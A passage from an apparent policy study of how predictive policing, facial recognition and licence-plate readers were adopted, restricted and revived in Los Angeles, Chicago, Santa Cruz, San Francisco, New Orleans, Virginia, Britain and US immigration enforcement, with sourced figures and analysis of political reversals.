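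Two of the eight areas that the inspector general's staff visited ignored the points, and three put people on their lists who had been arrested only for property crimes. Of the people on the lists, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, according to Courthouse News. Officers usually did not find the people they looked for.

### How the three cities stopped

The Los Angeles police adopted PredPol and LASER in 2011 under Chief Charlie Beck. In May 2018 the activist group Stop LAPD Spying Coalition published a critical report and asked for an audit, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The city's civilian Police Commission ordered one that August. The department stopped using its offender lists the same month, but the public didn't learn this until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime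 program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

The audit could not establish whether PredPol reduced crime, partly because the department's records were poor. The department's two tracking systems recorded 9 hours and 373 hours of patrols in predicted squares for the same area and year. About 74% of visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute. The most visited square, with 458 visits, contained a police facility.

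Chief Michel Moore ended the rest of LASER that April. He kept PredPol, with changes that the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported in October, and dropped it in April 2020. In a memo, he blamed the pandemic's effect on the city's finances. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told BuzzFeed News that organising was the reason.

Chicago's list ended on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant expired. The police had not obtained the model from the institute and had no plan for the money, staff or expertise needed to run it alone. Lori Lightfoot, who had succeeded Rahm Emanuel as mayor that May, may have been less attached to the programme, but the grant's expiry is enough to explain why the list ended. The inspector general addressed his criticisms, published in January 2020, to the interim police superintendent, Charlie Beck, who had recently retired from the Los Angeles police.

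Santa Cruz was the second place in the country, after Los Angeles, to try predictive policing. After a six-month pilot in 2011, police reported 11% fewer burglaries than in the previous six months, though only 4% fewer than in the same months a year earlier. PredPol set up its headquarters in the city. Ryan Coonerty, a former mayor, helped it raise more than $1 million, and Zach Friend, the police department's crime analyst, later sat on its board, according to Techwire.

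By about 2017, Santa Cruz police officers had mostly stopped using predictive policing software because they didn't think it worked. Mayor Justin Cummings and two council colleagues, Drew Glover and Chris Krohn, proposed a ban in January 2020. Voters then recalled Glover and Krohn after a campaign mainly about other things. The recall was the nearest thing to political turnover in any of the three cities, but KQED reports that the council still passed the ban unanimously in June, a month after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd.

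### Results, cost, audits and protest

Weak results alone didn't end these systems. Los Angeles kept PredPol for 13 months after an audit that failed to show it worked, and Chicago kept its list for three years after the evaluation of the pilot. If a tool's survival after a bad evaluation is a sign of one-way growth in enforcement powers, both cities showed that sign for a time.

Cost explains the timing of Los Angeles's decision to drop PredPol better than the decision itself. In March 2019 the city was getting the software free, and a year later Police Chief Michel Moore was citing costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). A department under pressure will give up a tool it can't defend before one it values. Protest mattered earlier, because Los Angeles probably wouldn't have had an audit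 without it. But Palo Alto and Mountain View also dropped the software, because they saw no results.

In the model's terms, the benefit of keeping the tool, *b*, had fallen close to zero, and the cost of getting rid of it, *k*, was negative for departments facing a bill. That is why police chiefs, who usually defend their powers, gave this one up themselves. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence about what happens to a tool that works.

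The Santa Cruz ban was also politically easy, because the police had already stopped using predictive policing and PredPol itself wrote in support of the ordinance. The council can allow the technology again by resolution if it finds that peer-reviewed research validates it and that it protects civil rights, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2020). Still, a future police chief in Santa Cruz would need a public council vote to restart the program, while Los Angeles and Chicago have no such ban. Oakland passed its own ban in January 2021, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*.

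### Where the data and staff went

The Los Angeles Police Department announced a new framework, Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, the same month it dropped PredPol. Architecture of Surveillance's *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing (DICFP)*, a critics' account, describes it as largely LASER reorganised under a new name, because police still collect information on particular places and people and use it to direct patrols. The critics were campaigning against the department, and a framework that mentions data is not necessarily a scoring system. But the department kept the crime reports, interview cards and arrest records that the old programmes used.

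PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers and some of its patents. SoundThinking already had a patrol-forecasting product developed from HunchLab, a rival program it bought in 2018, so Geolitica's customers could move to a less notorious competitor.

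Chicago's police began using HunchLab in 2017 in new district control rooms, where officers and analysts watched its forecasts alongside camera feeds and gunshot alerts. The rooms outlasted the Strategic Subject List. Many American police forces now run similar rooms, usually called real-time crime centres. These centres mainly help police respond to what is happening now, so they don't depend on accurate forecasts. They need far more data than PredPol, which used three facts about each reported crime.

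Chicago no longer gives nearly 400,000 people a violence score, and the Los Angeles police no longer post lists of 12 chronic offenders per area. These changes narrowed whom the police may single out and on what grounds, but the police can now search more data about everyone else.

Federal agencies went further than either city. According to Techdirt's *Predictive policing*, the news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing tips to local police, who then stopped drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

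### Britain carries on and the EU bans one kind

Kent Police, the force in Mohler's trial, stopped using PredPol in 2018 after paying about £100,000 a year for it. Other British forces kept forecasting, often with software they had built themselves. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that about three quarters of the country's forces had used some form of forecasting, and that 32 forecast places and 11 scored individuals. That August the Labour government announced £4 million for a national crime map that would use AI to predict where offences such as knife crime were likely, and that was due to be fully operational by 2030.

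Britain also had a change of party. Under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, the Ministry of Justice began a study, at first called the Homicide Prediction Project, of whether official data could better identify people likely to kill. Labour took office in July 2024, and the project was still under way when the campaign group Statewatch published documents it had obtained about the project in April 2025. Statewatch said the data covered between 100,000 and 500,000 people, some of whom had no convictions. The ministry replied that the project was only research and used data on convicted offenders. Neither party made an issue of the project, which, if the ministry is right, modestly extends the risk assessments that the probation service has made for more than 20 years.

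The European Union has gone furthest in restricting predictive policing by law. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. AI may still support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime.

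The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 would also have banned forecasts based on location or past offending, but member states' governments resisted, and the final text of 2024 left most of that out. Under the European Commission's guidelines, location-based forecasting generally falls outside the ban, so a police force in the EU could still buy software like PredPol. The ban also doesn't cover software that only links and searches police databases, which some German forces use.

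The EU AI Act bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling, and Chicago's list would test the word "solely". A score calculated from arrest records and age looks like profiling. But the department could have argued that its commanders weighed several other factors before visiting anyone, and its written rules did list the score as only one factor among several. LASER might fall outside the act, because analysts added up its points by hand and a simple sum is probably not an AI system under the act. The act treats predictions that a human officer supplements with other evidence as high-risk instead, and requires testing, documentation and human oversight. A police force that wants to keep scoring people could therefore add a second factor and have an officer sign off.

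## Facial recognition under changing majorities: San Francisco, New Orleans, Virginia and Britain

Santa Cruz banned predictive policing after its police had stopped using it, so nobody has had much reason to oppose the ban. Police forces do want facial recognition, so a ban on it has to survive their repeated requests for the tool. San Francisco, New Orleans and Virginia all passed bans or near-bans between 2019 and 2021. Virginia's was in force for a year and New Orleans's for nineteen months. San Francisco still has its ban, but in 2024 its voters weakened the approval rules that came with it. Britain has never banned police facial recognition or passed a law specifically to allow it. Police use grew under Conservative governments and then faster under Labour.

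### San Francisco

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's council, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8–1 to ban the police and other city departments from using facial recognition, the first such ban in a large American city. Aaron Peskin, a progressive Democrat, sponsored the ordinance, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned for it. A year earlier the ACLU had run photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The ban took little from the police, who had tested facial recognition on booking photos between 2013 and 2017 but weren't using it when the board voted.

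The ordinance also required every department to get the board's approval for a written policy before it bought or used any other surveillance tool. This was arguably the more ambitious part, because it covered tools that nobody had invented yet.

The mood changed after thieves ransacked shops around Union Square in November 2021. Mayor London Breed, a moderate Democrat, promised a harder line on crime. In June 2022 voters recalled the progressive district attorney, Chesa Boudin, and that September the board voted 7–4 to let police watch private security cameras live, with the owners' consent, for a trial period. Breed put Proposition E on the ballot of 5 March 2024 while running for re-election, and it passed with about 54% of the vote. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had already paid for cameras in several shopping districts, helped fund the campaign for it. The ACLU's local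 branch opposed the measure.

Under Proposition E, the police can use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they submit a policy for it, and can then keep using it unless the board votes to stop them. Board inaction, which blocked a tool under the 2019 rule, now allows it. Proposition E is also harder to undo than the ban, because a majority of supervisors could repeal the ban themselves, while repealing a measure passed by voters generally requires another public vote.

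Proposition E did not repeal the ban on facial recognition, but in May 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches for them since 2019. The ban doesn't bind federal agents, who have their own software. Breed lost the election that November to another moderate Democrat, Daniel Lurie. He kept the new rules and welcomed a gift of more than $9 million from Larsen and a police charity for the department's control room.

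### New Orleans

New Orleans started installing police cameras in late 2017 under a $40 million safety plan that also paid for plate readers and a control room. The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched*, a 2021 investigation by a local news site, describes how a resident, Dee Dee Green, joined a coalition against surveillance after finding a camera flashing red and blue over the community garden she managed. In November 2020 the police, who had earlier denied using facial recognition, acknowledged that a state intelligence centre had been running facial recognition searches for them. On 17 December the city council banned facial recognition and predictive policing. The ban's sponsor, Jason Williams, had just been elected district attorney.

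Murders in New Orleans began to rise during the pandemic, and by 2022 it had one of the highest murder rates of any large American city. Its police force was also losing officers. Elections in late 2021 replaced five of the seven city council members. Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police asked to use facial recognition again, and on 21 July 2022 the new council voted 4 to 2 to allow it. Nearly everyone on both sides was a Democrat.

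Officers could ask the state centre to search a still image only in cases of violent crime and with a supervisor's approval. A match alone could not justify an arrest, and the department had to report its searches to the council. Politico obtained those reports in 2023. In about the first ten months, the centre completed 15 searches, 14 of them for Black suspects. Nine found no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and police made one arrest.

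Those reports left out most of what was happening. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that since early 2023 officers had been receiving live alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, that runs a network of cameras on private buildings. More than 200 of the cameras compared passing faces with Project NOLA's watchlist, and the alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, some for non-violent offences. The 2022 ordinance did not allow any of this. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had suspended the alerts in April while lawyers examined them.

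The suspension applied only to the city's police. Project NOLA owned the cameras, the software and the watchlist, so the council could not shut them down by withdrawing police authority. Ten men escaped from the city jail three days before the *Post* published its story, and Project NOLA's cameras helped the state police find one of them within hours. Council members soon introduced an ordinance that would have legalised live alerts. Local civil liberties groups opposed it, and the council postponed a vote that summer.

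The city has been warier of federal help. In September 2026 Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*, reported that New Orleans was the latest city to turn down a $300 million grant programme from the Trump administration for high-tech policing. A Democratic city that had spent four years loosening its own rules would not take this money, which suggests that who holds a tool mattered there more than the tool itself. (Refusing the grant does nothing about the cameras already on private walls.)

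### Virginia

Democrats controlled Virginia's governorship and both chambers of its legislature in early 2021, when Delegate Lashrecse Aird proposed to bar local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a later statute expressly authorised it. The state police were exempt. *The Virginian-Pilot* had reported that gang detectives in Norfolk were using Clearview AI without their chief's knowledge. Clearview built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web. Many Republicans also supported the bill, so it is hard to call it a Democratic ban. It took effect on 1 July 2021.

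That November, Republican Glenn Youngkin won the governorship and his party took the House of Delegates, 52 seats to 48. Aird lost her seat. Police chiefs had been complaining that the near-ban deprived detectives of leads in serious cases, and in 2022 the legislature replaced it. But Scott Surovell, a Democrat, sponsored the replacement, and Democrats still controlled the Senate. The Republican gains probably made the new law easier to pass, but it also needed Democratic votes.

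Since 1 July 2022, Virginia's police have been allowed to use facial recognition for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a body. The software must score at least 98% in federal accuracy tests and perform about equally well across demographic groups. Police may not use it to track people live in public places, and a match cannot by itself establish probable cause. Departments must publish yearly figures.

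Virginia's 2022 law is a sharp retreat from its 2021 restrictions, but it still leaves local police with less freedom than they had before 2021, when Norfolk's detectives worked with no state rules at all. New Orleans also went from no rules to a ban to conditional permission on paper, but its officers ignored the conditions for two years. A short-lived ban can therefore still do some good if it makes police negotiate for powers they previously used without permission.

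The repeal of two of the three bans also makes such bans look more fragile than they are, because reversals get more attention than bans that stay in place. Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, all passed bans in 2020 or early 2021 that survived the rise in crime.

### How Britain's use grew

London's Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, under a Conservative government, and South Wales Police followed in 2017. The Met moved from trials to regular use in 2020. In October 2023 the Conservative policing minister, Chris Philp, urged chief constables to use live facial recognition more widely and to double their searches of stored images. That month 65 MPs and peers, including the Conservative David Davis and the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey, called for an immediate stop to live use.

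Labour won the general election of July 2024. Later that month a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, and false claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker fuelled riots. On 1 August the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised wider use of facial recognition against the rioters.

British police scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* (2025). They deployed live camera vans at least 256 times, up from 63. Labour governed for only about half of 2024, so much of this growth was already under way when it took office. The new government then paid for more vans. A minister's answer in *Live Facial Recognition*, on the website of John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP who had raised concerns, gives a figure of over £3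 million for ten mobile units. By July 2026 ministers were spending more than £11 million on 40 more, according to Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* (2026). The Home Office, the interior ministry, says this money will triple the number of vans, which would imply that there were about 20 before.

### What the cameras find

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers the year to September 2025. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives the numbers of faces scanned and arrests made in the 2025 calendar year, and the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the number of false alerts. The London totals include some of the arrests at Croydon, in south London, where the force fixed cameras to street furniture instead of parking a van.

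| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| London, 2025 | over 3.5 million | 1,010 | 12 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 1 |
| Rail police trial, London, 2026 | over 500,000 | none directly | 1 |

Biometric Update reported the Croydon scans and false alert in *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The railway police's trial cost £320,000, as Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

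About one face in 300,000 set off a false alert in the year to September 2025, a lower rate than critics of the early trials would have predicted. Officers didn't stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The false alert rate depends on the threshold for a match, which the Met typically sets at 0.64.

Eight of those ten people were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the share of black people among those scanned. If that share had been 40%, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. Black people make up about 14% of London's population, though the Met sends the vans to some areas where the share is much higher. Even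 if the software treated every group equally well, a watchlist containing many black faces could also cause the imbalance, because false matches tend to be between people who look alike.

These figures don't cover retrospective searches, where a mistake can do more harm because no officer is standing next to the person to compare faces. In early 2026 police arrested a South Asian man at his home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away, after a Home Office algorithm wrongly matched him to security footage. Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, told the House of Lords that police held him for nearly ten hours.

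The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker than the evidence that they find wanted people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the year before. Without a similar area that had no cameras to compare it with, nobody can tell how much of that fall would have happened anyway. The rail trial scanned slightly more faces than Croydon's cameras but led directly to no arrests, so the results depend a lot on the place and the watchlist.

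### Rules the police write for themselves

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whose face South Wales Police had scanned, won a partial victory in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The judges found that the force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Forces could fix the problem by writing better rules, without Parliament having to act, and in September 2024 the Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy.

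Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, then challenged that policy. Thompson, a black community worker, was stopped near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him to a photograph of his brother. When he declined to give fingerprints, officers threatened to arrest him. The High Court dismissed their case on 21 April 2026. Its *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the policy allows live use only in crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security at places such as major events, or where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and consider whether it would discourage lawful protest. The judges thought these rules left little room for an individual officer to act on a hunch.

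The claimants had argued only that the policy was too vague to count as law. They did not ask the court to decide whether scanning millions of people to make a thousand arrests was proportionate. Page (2026) considers what their argument left unanswered in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. The claimants planned to appeal, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

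Both cases made the rules clearer, and the police used live facial recognition much more after each one. When a court asks for clear rules, the police can win approval by writing them, and they can later rewrite them without a vote. Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, objects in *Live Facial Recognition in London* that no Act of Parliament specifically permits the practice.

### The promised law

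The government opened a consultation on a legal framework on 4 December 2025 and closed it on 12 February 2026. While ministers considered the responses, the Liberal Democrats tried to add limits to a policing bill in the House of Lords. One amendment would have barred live facial recognition at protests under police-imposed conditions until Parliament approved a code of practice. Parallel Parliament's *Report (4th Day) (Continued)* (2026) shows that the Conservative front bench and the Labour minister, Lord Hanson, both opposed it, largely because the government had not yet responded to the consultation. Doocey withdrew the amendment.

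She did force a vote the same day, 9 March, on an amendment to stop police running face searches on driving-licence records. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, by the Green peer Jenny Jones, it would only have written the government's stated position into law. The amendment lost by 123 votes to 40. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) lists 117 Labour peers against and 38 Liberal Democrats in favour. The only Conservative who voted supported it. The Labour peers against included Shami Chakrabarti, a former director of the campaign group Liberty. In August 2025 she was quoted criticising the new vans in The Independent's *Police camera van rollout slammed as move toward ‘total surveillance society’*.

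Hanson had promised a response to the consultation by the summer, but it came on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) commits the government to a statute containing specific powers and duties, a statutory code and a single independent watchdog. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog could ask a court to stop it using the technology. William Webster, the official who currently oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but he wanted to know what "necessary" and "proportionate" would mean, which rules would be in the statute itself and whether the watchdog would have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to present its Police Reform Bill.

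Meanwhile, the Met was preparing in June 2026 to extend live scanning to the West End and Soho (Computer Weekly, *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*, 2026). It planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street for December (Crow's Nest, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026). In late November it gave 100 officers phones that can identify people on the spot, in a six-month trial (Privacy International, 2026). The Home Office also plans to use live scanning in immigration enforcement, after a trial at the ferry port of Holyhead (Harkness, *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister*, 2026). Ministers defend the technology by pointing to rapists and kidnappers, and immigration enforcement would be a new purpose for it.

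Scotland's government, by contrast, intends to settle whether live facial recognition is lawful before any police deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026). The European Union, which Britain has left, wrote its limits into law.

### The next government's cameras

Critics from several parties have warned ministers about how their successors might use facial recognition. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that once live scanning at protests was normal it would be "very hard to row back". Carlo, in The Spectator's *The sinister rise of facial-recognition Britain*, called it a short leap from using the cameras on criminals to using them on critics of the state. *UK Expands Police Facial Recognition Despite Legal Concerns*, from a news aggregator, says Labour probably won't enjoy seeing the next Conservative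 government in control of the cameras, but doesn't attribute this view to anyone.

Labour can answer, fairly convincingly, that the Conservatives would buy the cameras anyway. In August 2026 the Conservatives called for mandatory facial recognition checks, which a critic opposed in Conservative Home's *The Conservatives forget civil liberties in their call to mandate facial recognition*. In the model's terms, *q* is close to 1, so holding back would protect Labour's supporters from very little. The next government may not be Conservative. Reform UK, an anti-immigration party, led national polls for most of 2025, and a Reform government would have obvious uses for cameras that already check for immigration offenders.

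Labour can still decide what its successor inherits besides the cameras. The Met says it immediately deletes the faces of people who don't match, and as long as it does, there is no archive of who walked where. Doocey was sceptical and wanted somebody to check. As a member of London's police authority, she had found that nearly 60% of the police stations she visited ignored the rules for storing and destroying samples. A statute that provided for an inspector would help more than a promise in police policy, though a new House of Commons majority could amend the statute.

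Ministers and police chiefs mostly respond by citing results. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cites more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, a quarter of which were for violence against women and girls. He also says that about 80% of Londoners support live use, and he has warned Parliament against over-regulating.

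This is a strong reason to keep the cameras, and it explains their survival better than inertia does. But it doesn't address the objection, because the cameras will find people just as efficiently when someone else decides who is wanted.

### What moved each majority

Crime did the most to reverse the American bans. Shop thefts and an approaching mayoral election prompted Breed's campaign in San Francisco, with money from a donor who wanted more cameras. Murders and a shrinking police force led New Orleans to reverse its ban. In Virginia, police chiefs had more influence than any single crime, and the law they opposed was so strict that a Democratic senator was willing to rewrite it. In Britain, the Southport riots gave Labour an early reason to commit to facial recognition, but the police had already built the programme and used it to make arrests.

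Party explains less here than it does in the model of two rival factions. San Francisco and New Orleans changed course under continuous Democratic government, as moderates or newcomers replaced progressives. In Virginia a change of party control helped, but members of both parties had voted for the near-ban, and replacing it took votes from both. The main British parties agree, and the steadiest opposition comes from the Liberal Democrats and Greens, who don't expect to run the Home Office, and from a few rebels in the larger parties. The clearest sign of partisanship is New Orleans's refusal of Trump's grant, which was more about federal involvement in the system than about the city's own use of it.

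The permissions have also stayed in place after the crime that prompted them fell. In 2024, San Francisco had fewer murders than in any year since the early 1960s, and New Orleans had fewer than half as many as in 2022. San Francisco kept Proposition E, and by the summer of 2025 the New Orleans council was debating whether to expand the cameras' permitted uses.

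## Face scans and licence-plate readers in US immigration enforcement

A city's ban on facial recognition applies only to its own employees. Since May 2025, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have been able to photograph people on American streets and search federal databases for their faces. Their app, Mobile Fortify, is new, but most of the photos it searches come from visa applications and border crossings, collected under presidents of both parties. Federal agents also gained access to the licence-plate readers that cities had bought to solve crimes. Nobody has managed to stop the agents from scanning faces, but about 280 local governments have given up their plate readers.

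### Photographs taken at the border

In 2002 Congress passed a law, with no recorded votes against it, requiring visas to carry biometric identifiers such as photographs and fingerprints. George W. Bush's administration began photographing and fingerprinting foreign visitors at airports in January 2004. Under Barack Obama, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tested software that compared travellers' faces with stored pictures. In Donald Trump's first term, the agency turned those tests into the Traveler Verification Service, and Joe Biden's administration extended it to more airports.

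The Biden administration also collected photographs of migrants' faces from people who volunteered them. From January 2023, migrants in Mexico could book a border appointment through an app called CBP One, which asked them for a photograph. More than 900,000 people got appointments. Trump shut down the booking system on his first day back in office, and that spring his administration emailed many of the people admitted through it and told them to leave. They were among the easiest migrants for the government to find because they had already identified themselves to it.

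The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, now holds more than 1.2 billion face images in the databases that Mobile Fortify draws on, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A frequent traveller may account for dozens of those images. A 2025 privacy document lists more than 200 million images for the app, so a single scan may not search everything the department has.

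### What happens in a scan

An agent photographs someone's face with a phone app, which sends the picture and the location to the border agency's matching service. The service searches stored photographs for a close enough match. If it finds one, the agent sees the person's name and date of birth and can see immigration records, such as an order to leave the country. The app can also read fingerprints through the phone's camera.

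People stopped on the street have no right to refuse a face scan, according to the internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The Department of Homeland Security keeps the photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a US citizen. CBP uses the same matching service at airports, but its policy there is to delete citizens' photographs within 12 hours.

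The border photographs were originally taken to check that travellers were the people named in their passports. Immigration agents now use them, through the Mobile Fortify app, to identify strangers and find out whether the government can deport them. This scope creep required no new cameras at the border and no vote in Congress. In a January 2026 lawsuit against the Department of Homeland Security over its immigration operations, Illinois and Chicago put the number of scans at more than 100,000.

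### How far to trust a match

At an airport, the software usually compares a passenger with the people due on the same flight, perhaps a few hundred faces, in good light and with the passenger facing the camera. On the street, it searches millions of faces. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in every billion comparisons (an invented rate), a search of 300 faces would almost never produce a false match, but a search of 200 million would produce at least one about 18% of the time, and a search of 1.2 billion about 70% of the time. A stricter threshold would lower these figures, but the software would miss more true matches.

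A face scan can also only identify someone correctly if their photo is in the database. Someone who overstayed a visa is probably there, while someone who crossed the border undetected may not be. Many American citizens who have never applied for a passport aren't there either, so any match for one of them is wrong.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, reported that ICE officials treat a face-scan match as a "definitive determination" of a person's status, even if a birth certificate contradicts it. In court testimony that became public in January 2026, a border official described two scans of a woman detained in Oregon. The scans returned different names, and both were wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a match shouldn't outweigh a birth certificate.

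The department has published no error rate for street scans. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the department's own list of AI systems still showed the app's impact assessment, independent review and appeal process as unfinished after agents had started using it. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) is a hostile commentary, but its description of the app as "unproven" is fair.

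The department defends Mobile Fortify as a lawful way to check identity quickly and accurately. It says the app is deliberately set to require a close match, searches only limited border datasets and takes nothing from social media. There is also a reasonable argument that the app can help citizens. Immigration officers may already question people they believe to be foreigners about their right to be in the country, and a citizen is better off being cleared by a scan in seconds than held in a van for three hours while someone looks for her papers. But that argument holds only if officers accept other proof when the scan is wrong, and it doesn't justify keeping her photograph until 2041.

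### Protesters, observers and local police

Agents began using the app on a wider range of people within its first year. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (July 2025) criticised its use on activists, and Bloomberg found that agents had run face searches on American protesters while detaining them.

Some people who only watched the agents now fear ending up in federal files. In January 2026 an agent told a woman filming him in Maine that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The department denied having any such database. Nicole Cleland, who had followed an agent's car in a suburb of Minneapolis, said in a court declaration that he addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later she lost her membership of a programme that speeds trusted travellers through airports.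 She couldn't show that the two events were connected, but a connection is technically possible. Court records from the observers' lawsuit in Maine show how ICE's files on a person can reach the officers who screen travellers at the border (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*).

ICE also plans to give a similar app to local police. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that more than a thousand agencies could get it. The project's privacy document dates from September 2025. A local officer would photograph someone, and the software would search more than 250 million visa and homeland security records. The officer would then get either a message not to detain the person for ICE or a reference code for requesting more information from ICE. The department would keep every photograph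 for 15 years, including those that matched nobody.

The officers who qualify work under section 287(g) of US immigration law, which since 1996 has let ICE deputise state and local police. Obama's administration stopped the version that covers street patrols in 2012. Biden criticised these agreements as a candidate but left most of them in place as president. Obama's reversal lasted longer than most of those described so far, but because the statute remained in force, Trump could revive the street version in January 2025 without asking Congress. By early 2026, ICE had more than 1,300 agreements with over 1,100 agencies.

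### The directive that disappeared

In September 2023, under Biden, the Department of Homeland Security adopted Directive 026-11, which stated that the department did not use face recognition for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring". The directive barred officials from using a match as the sole basis for civil enforcement, which includes deportation, and required them to review each use of the technology. It was still on the department's website on 14 February 2025 but was removed soon afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

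The department described this as routine maintenance and denied any change in policy. In a May 2025 report, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, wrote that the board could not establish whether the directive still applied. The board itself was not functioning at the time because Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members that January. This account comes from Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*.

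If the directive is still in force, an agent who lets a match override a birth certificate is probably breaking it. If it isn't, the department's statement was wrong. Either way, people outside the department can do little, because they generally can't enforce an internal directive in court. In the model's terms, Biden's officials wrote a limit that their successors could remove freely. If Congress had put the same limit in a statute, removing it would have taken a vote in both houses.

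The directive also did not stop the department from buying face recognition. In September 2024, under Biden, ICE ordered up to $1.1 million of software services from Clearview AI, the company whose tool Norfolk's detectives had used. A year later, under Trump, the agency signed a follow-on contract worth up to $9.2 million. Clearview had agreed in a court settlement not to sell to police in Illinois, but the settlement didn't cover federal agencies. ICE signed the new contract as it began a large operation around Chicago.

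Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to suspend Mobile Fortify, and members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict it. None has become law, and Trump could veto any that passed.

### Who could search the cities' cameras

Cities had more control over their plate readers, although many didn't realise how widely they were sharing the data. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, has more than 120,000 cameras across the country, which police departments and some private customers rent along with access to its software. A department can search its own records, share them with chosen neighbours or join a national lookup, in which thousands of agencies can search one another's cameras. The national search is the company's main attraction, because stolen cars can be driven out of the city. It also means that a sheriff in Texas may be able to search cameras that a council in Oregon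 voted to install.

Federal agents gained access to local police licence-plate readers in several ways. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (University of Washington Center for Human Rights, October 2025) examined police records from Washington state and found that at least eight forces there had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol that year. The Border Patrol also had access to the cameras of at least ten forces that hadn't explicitly agreed to it. In other cases, local officers elsewhere in the country ran searches for immigration agents.

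Illinois law restricts the use of plate data for immigration enforcement. Two months earlier, an audit of 12 agencies by the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, had similarly found that CBP could get data from cameras in the state, and he ordered Flock to cut off federal access, according to Particle.news' *Flock Safety Pauses Federal Pilots*. The company then paused trial programmes with two federal agencies. It had earlier insisted it had no federal contracts, as the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, pointed out in *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025). The firm thought the pause would protect very little, and one reason to agree is that it did not stop local officers from searching on a federal agent's behalf.

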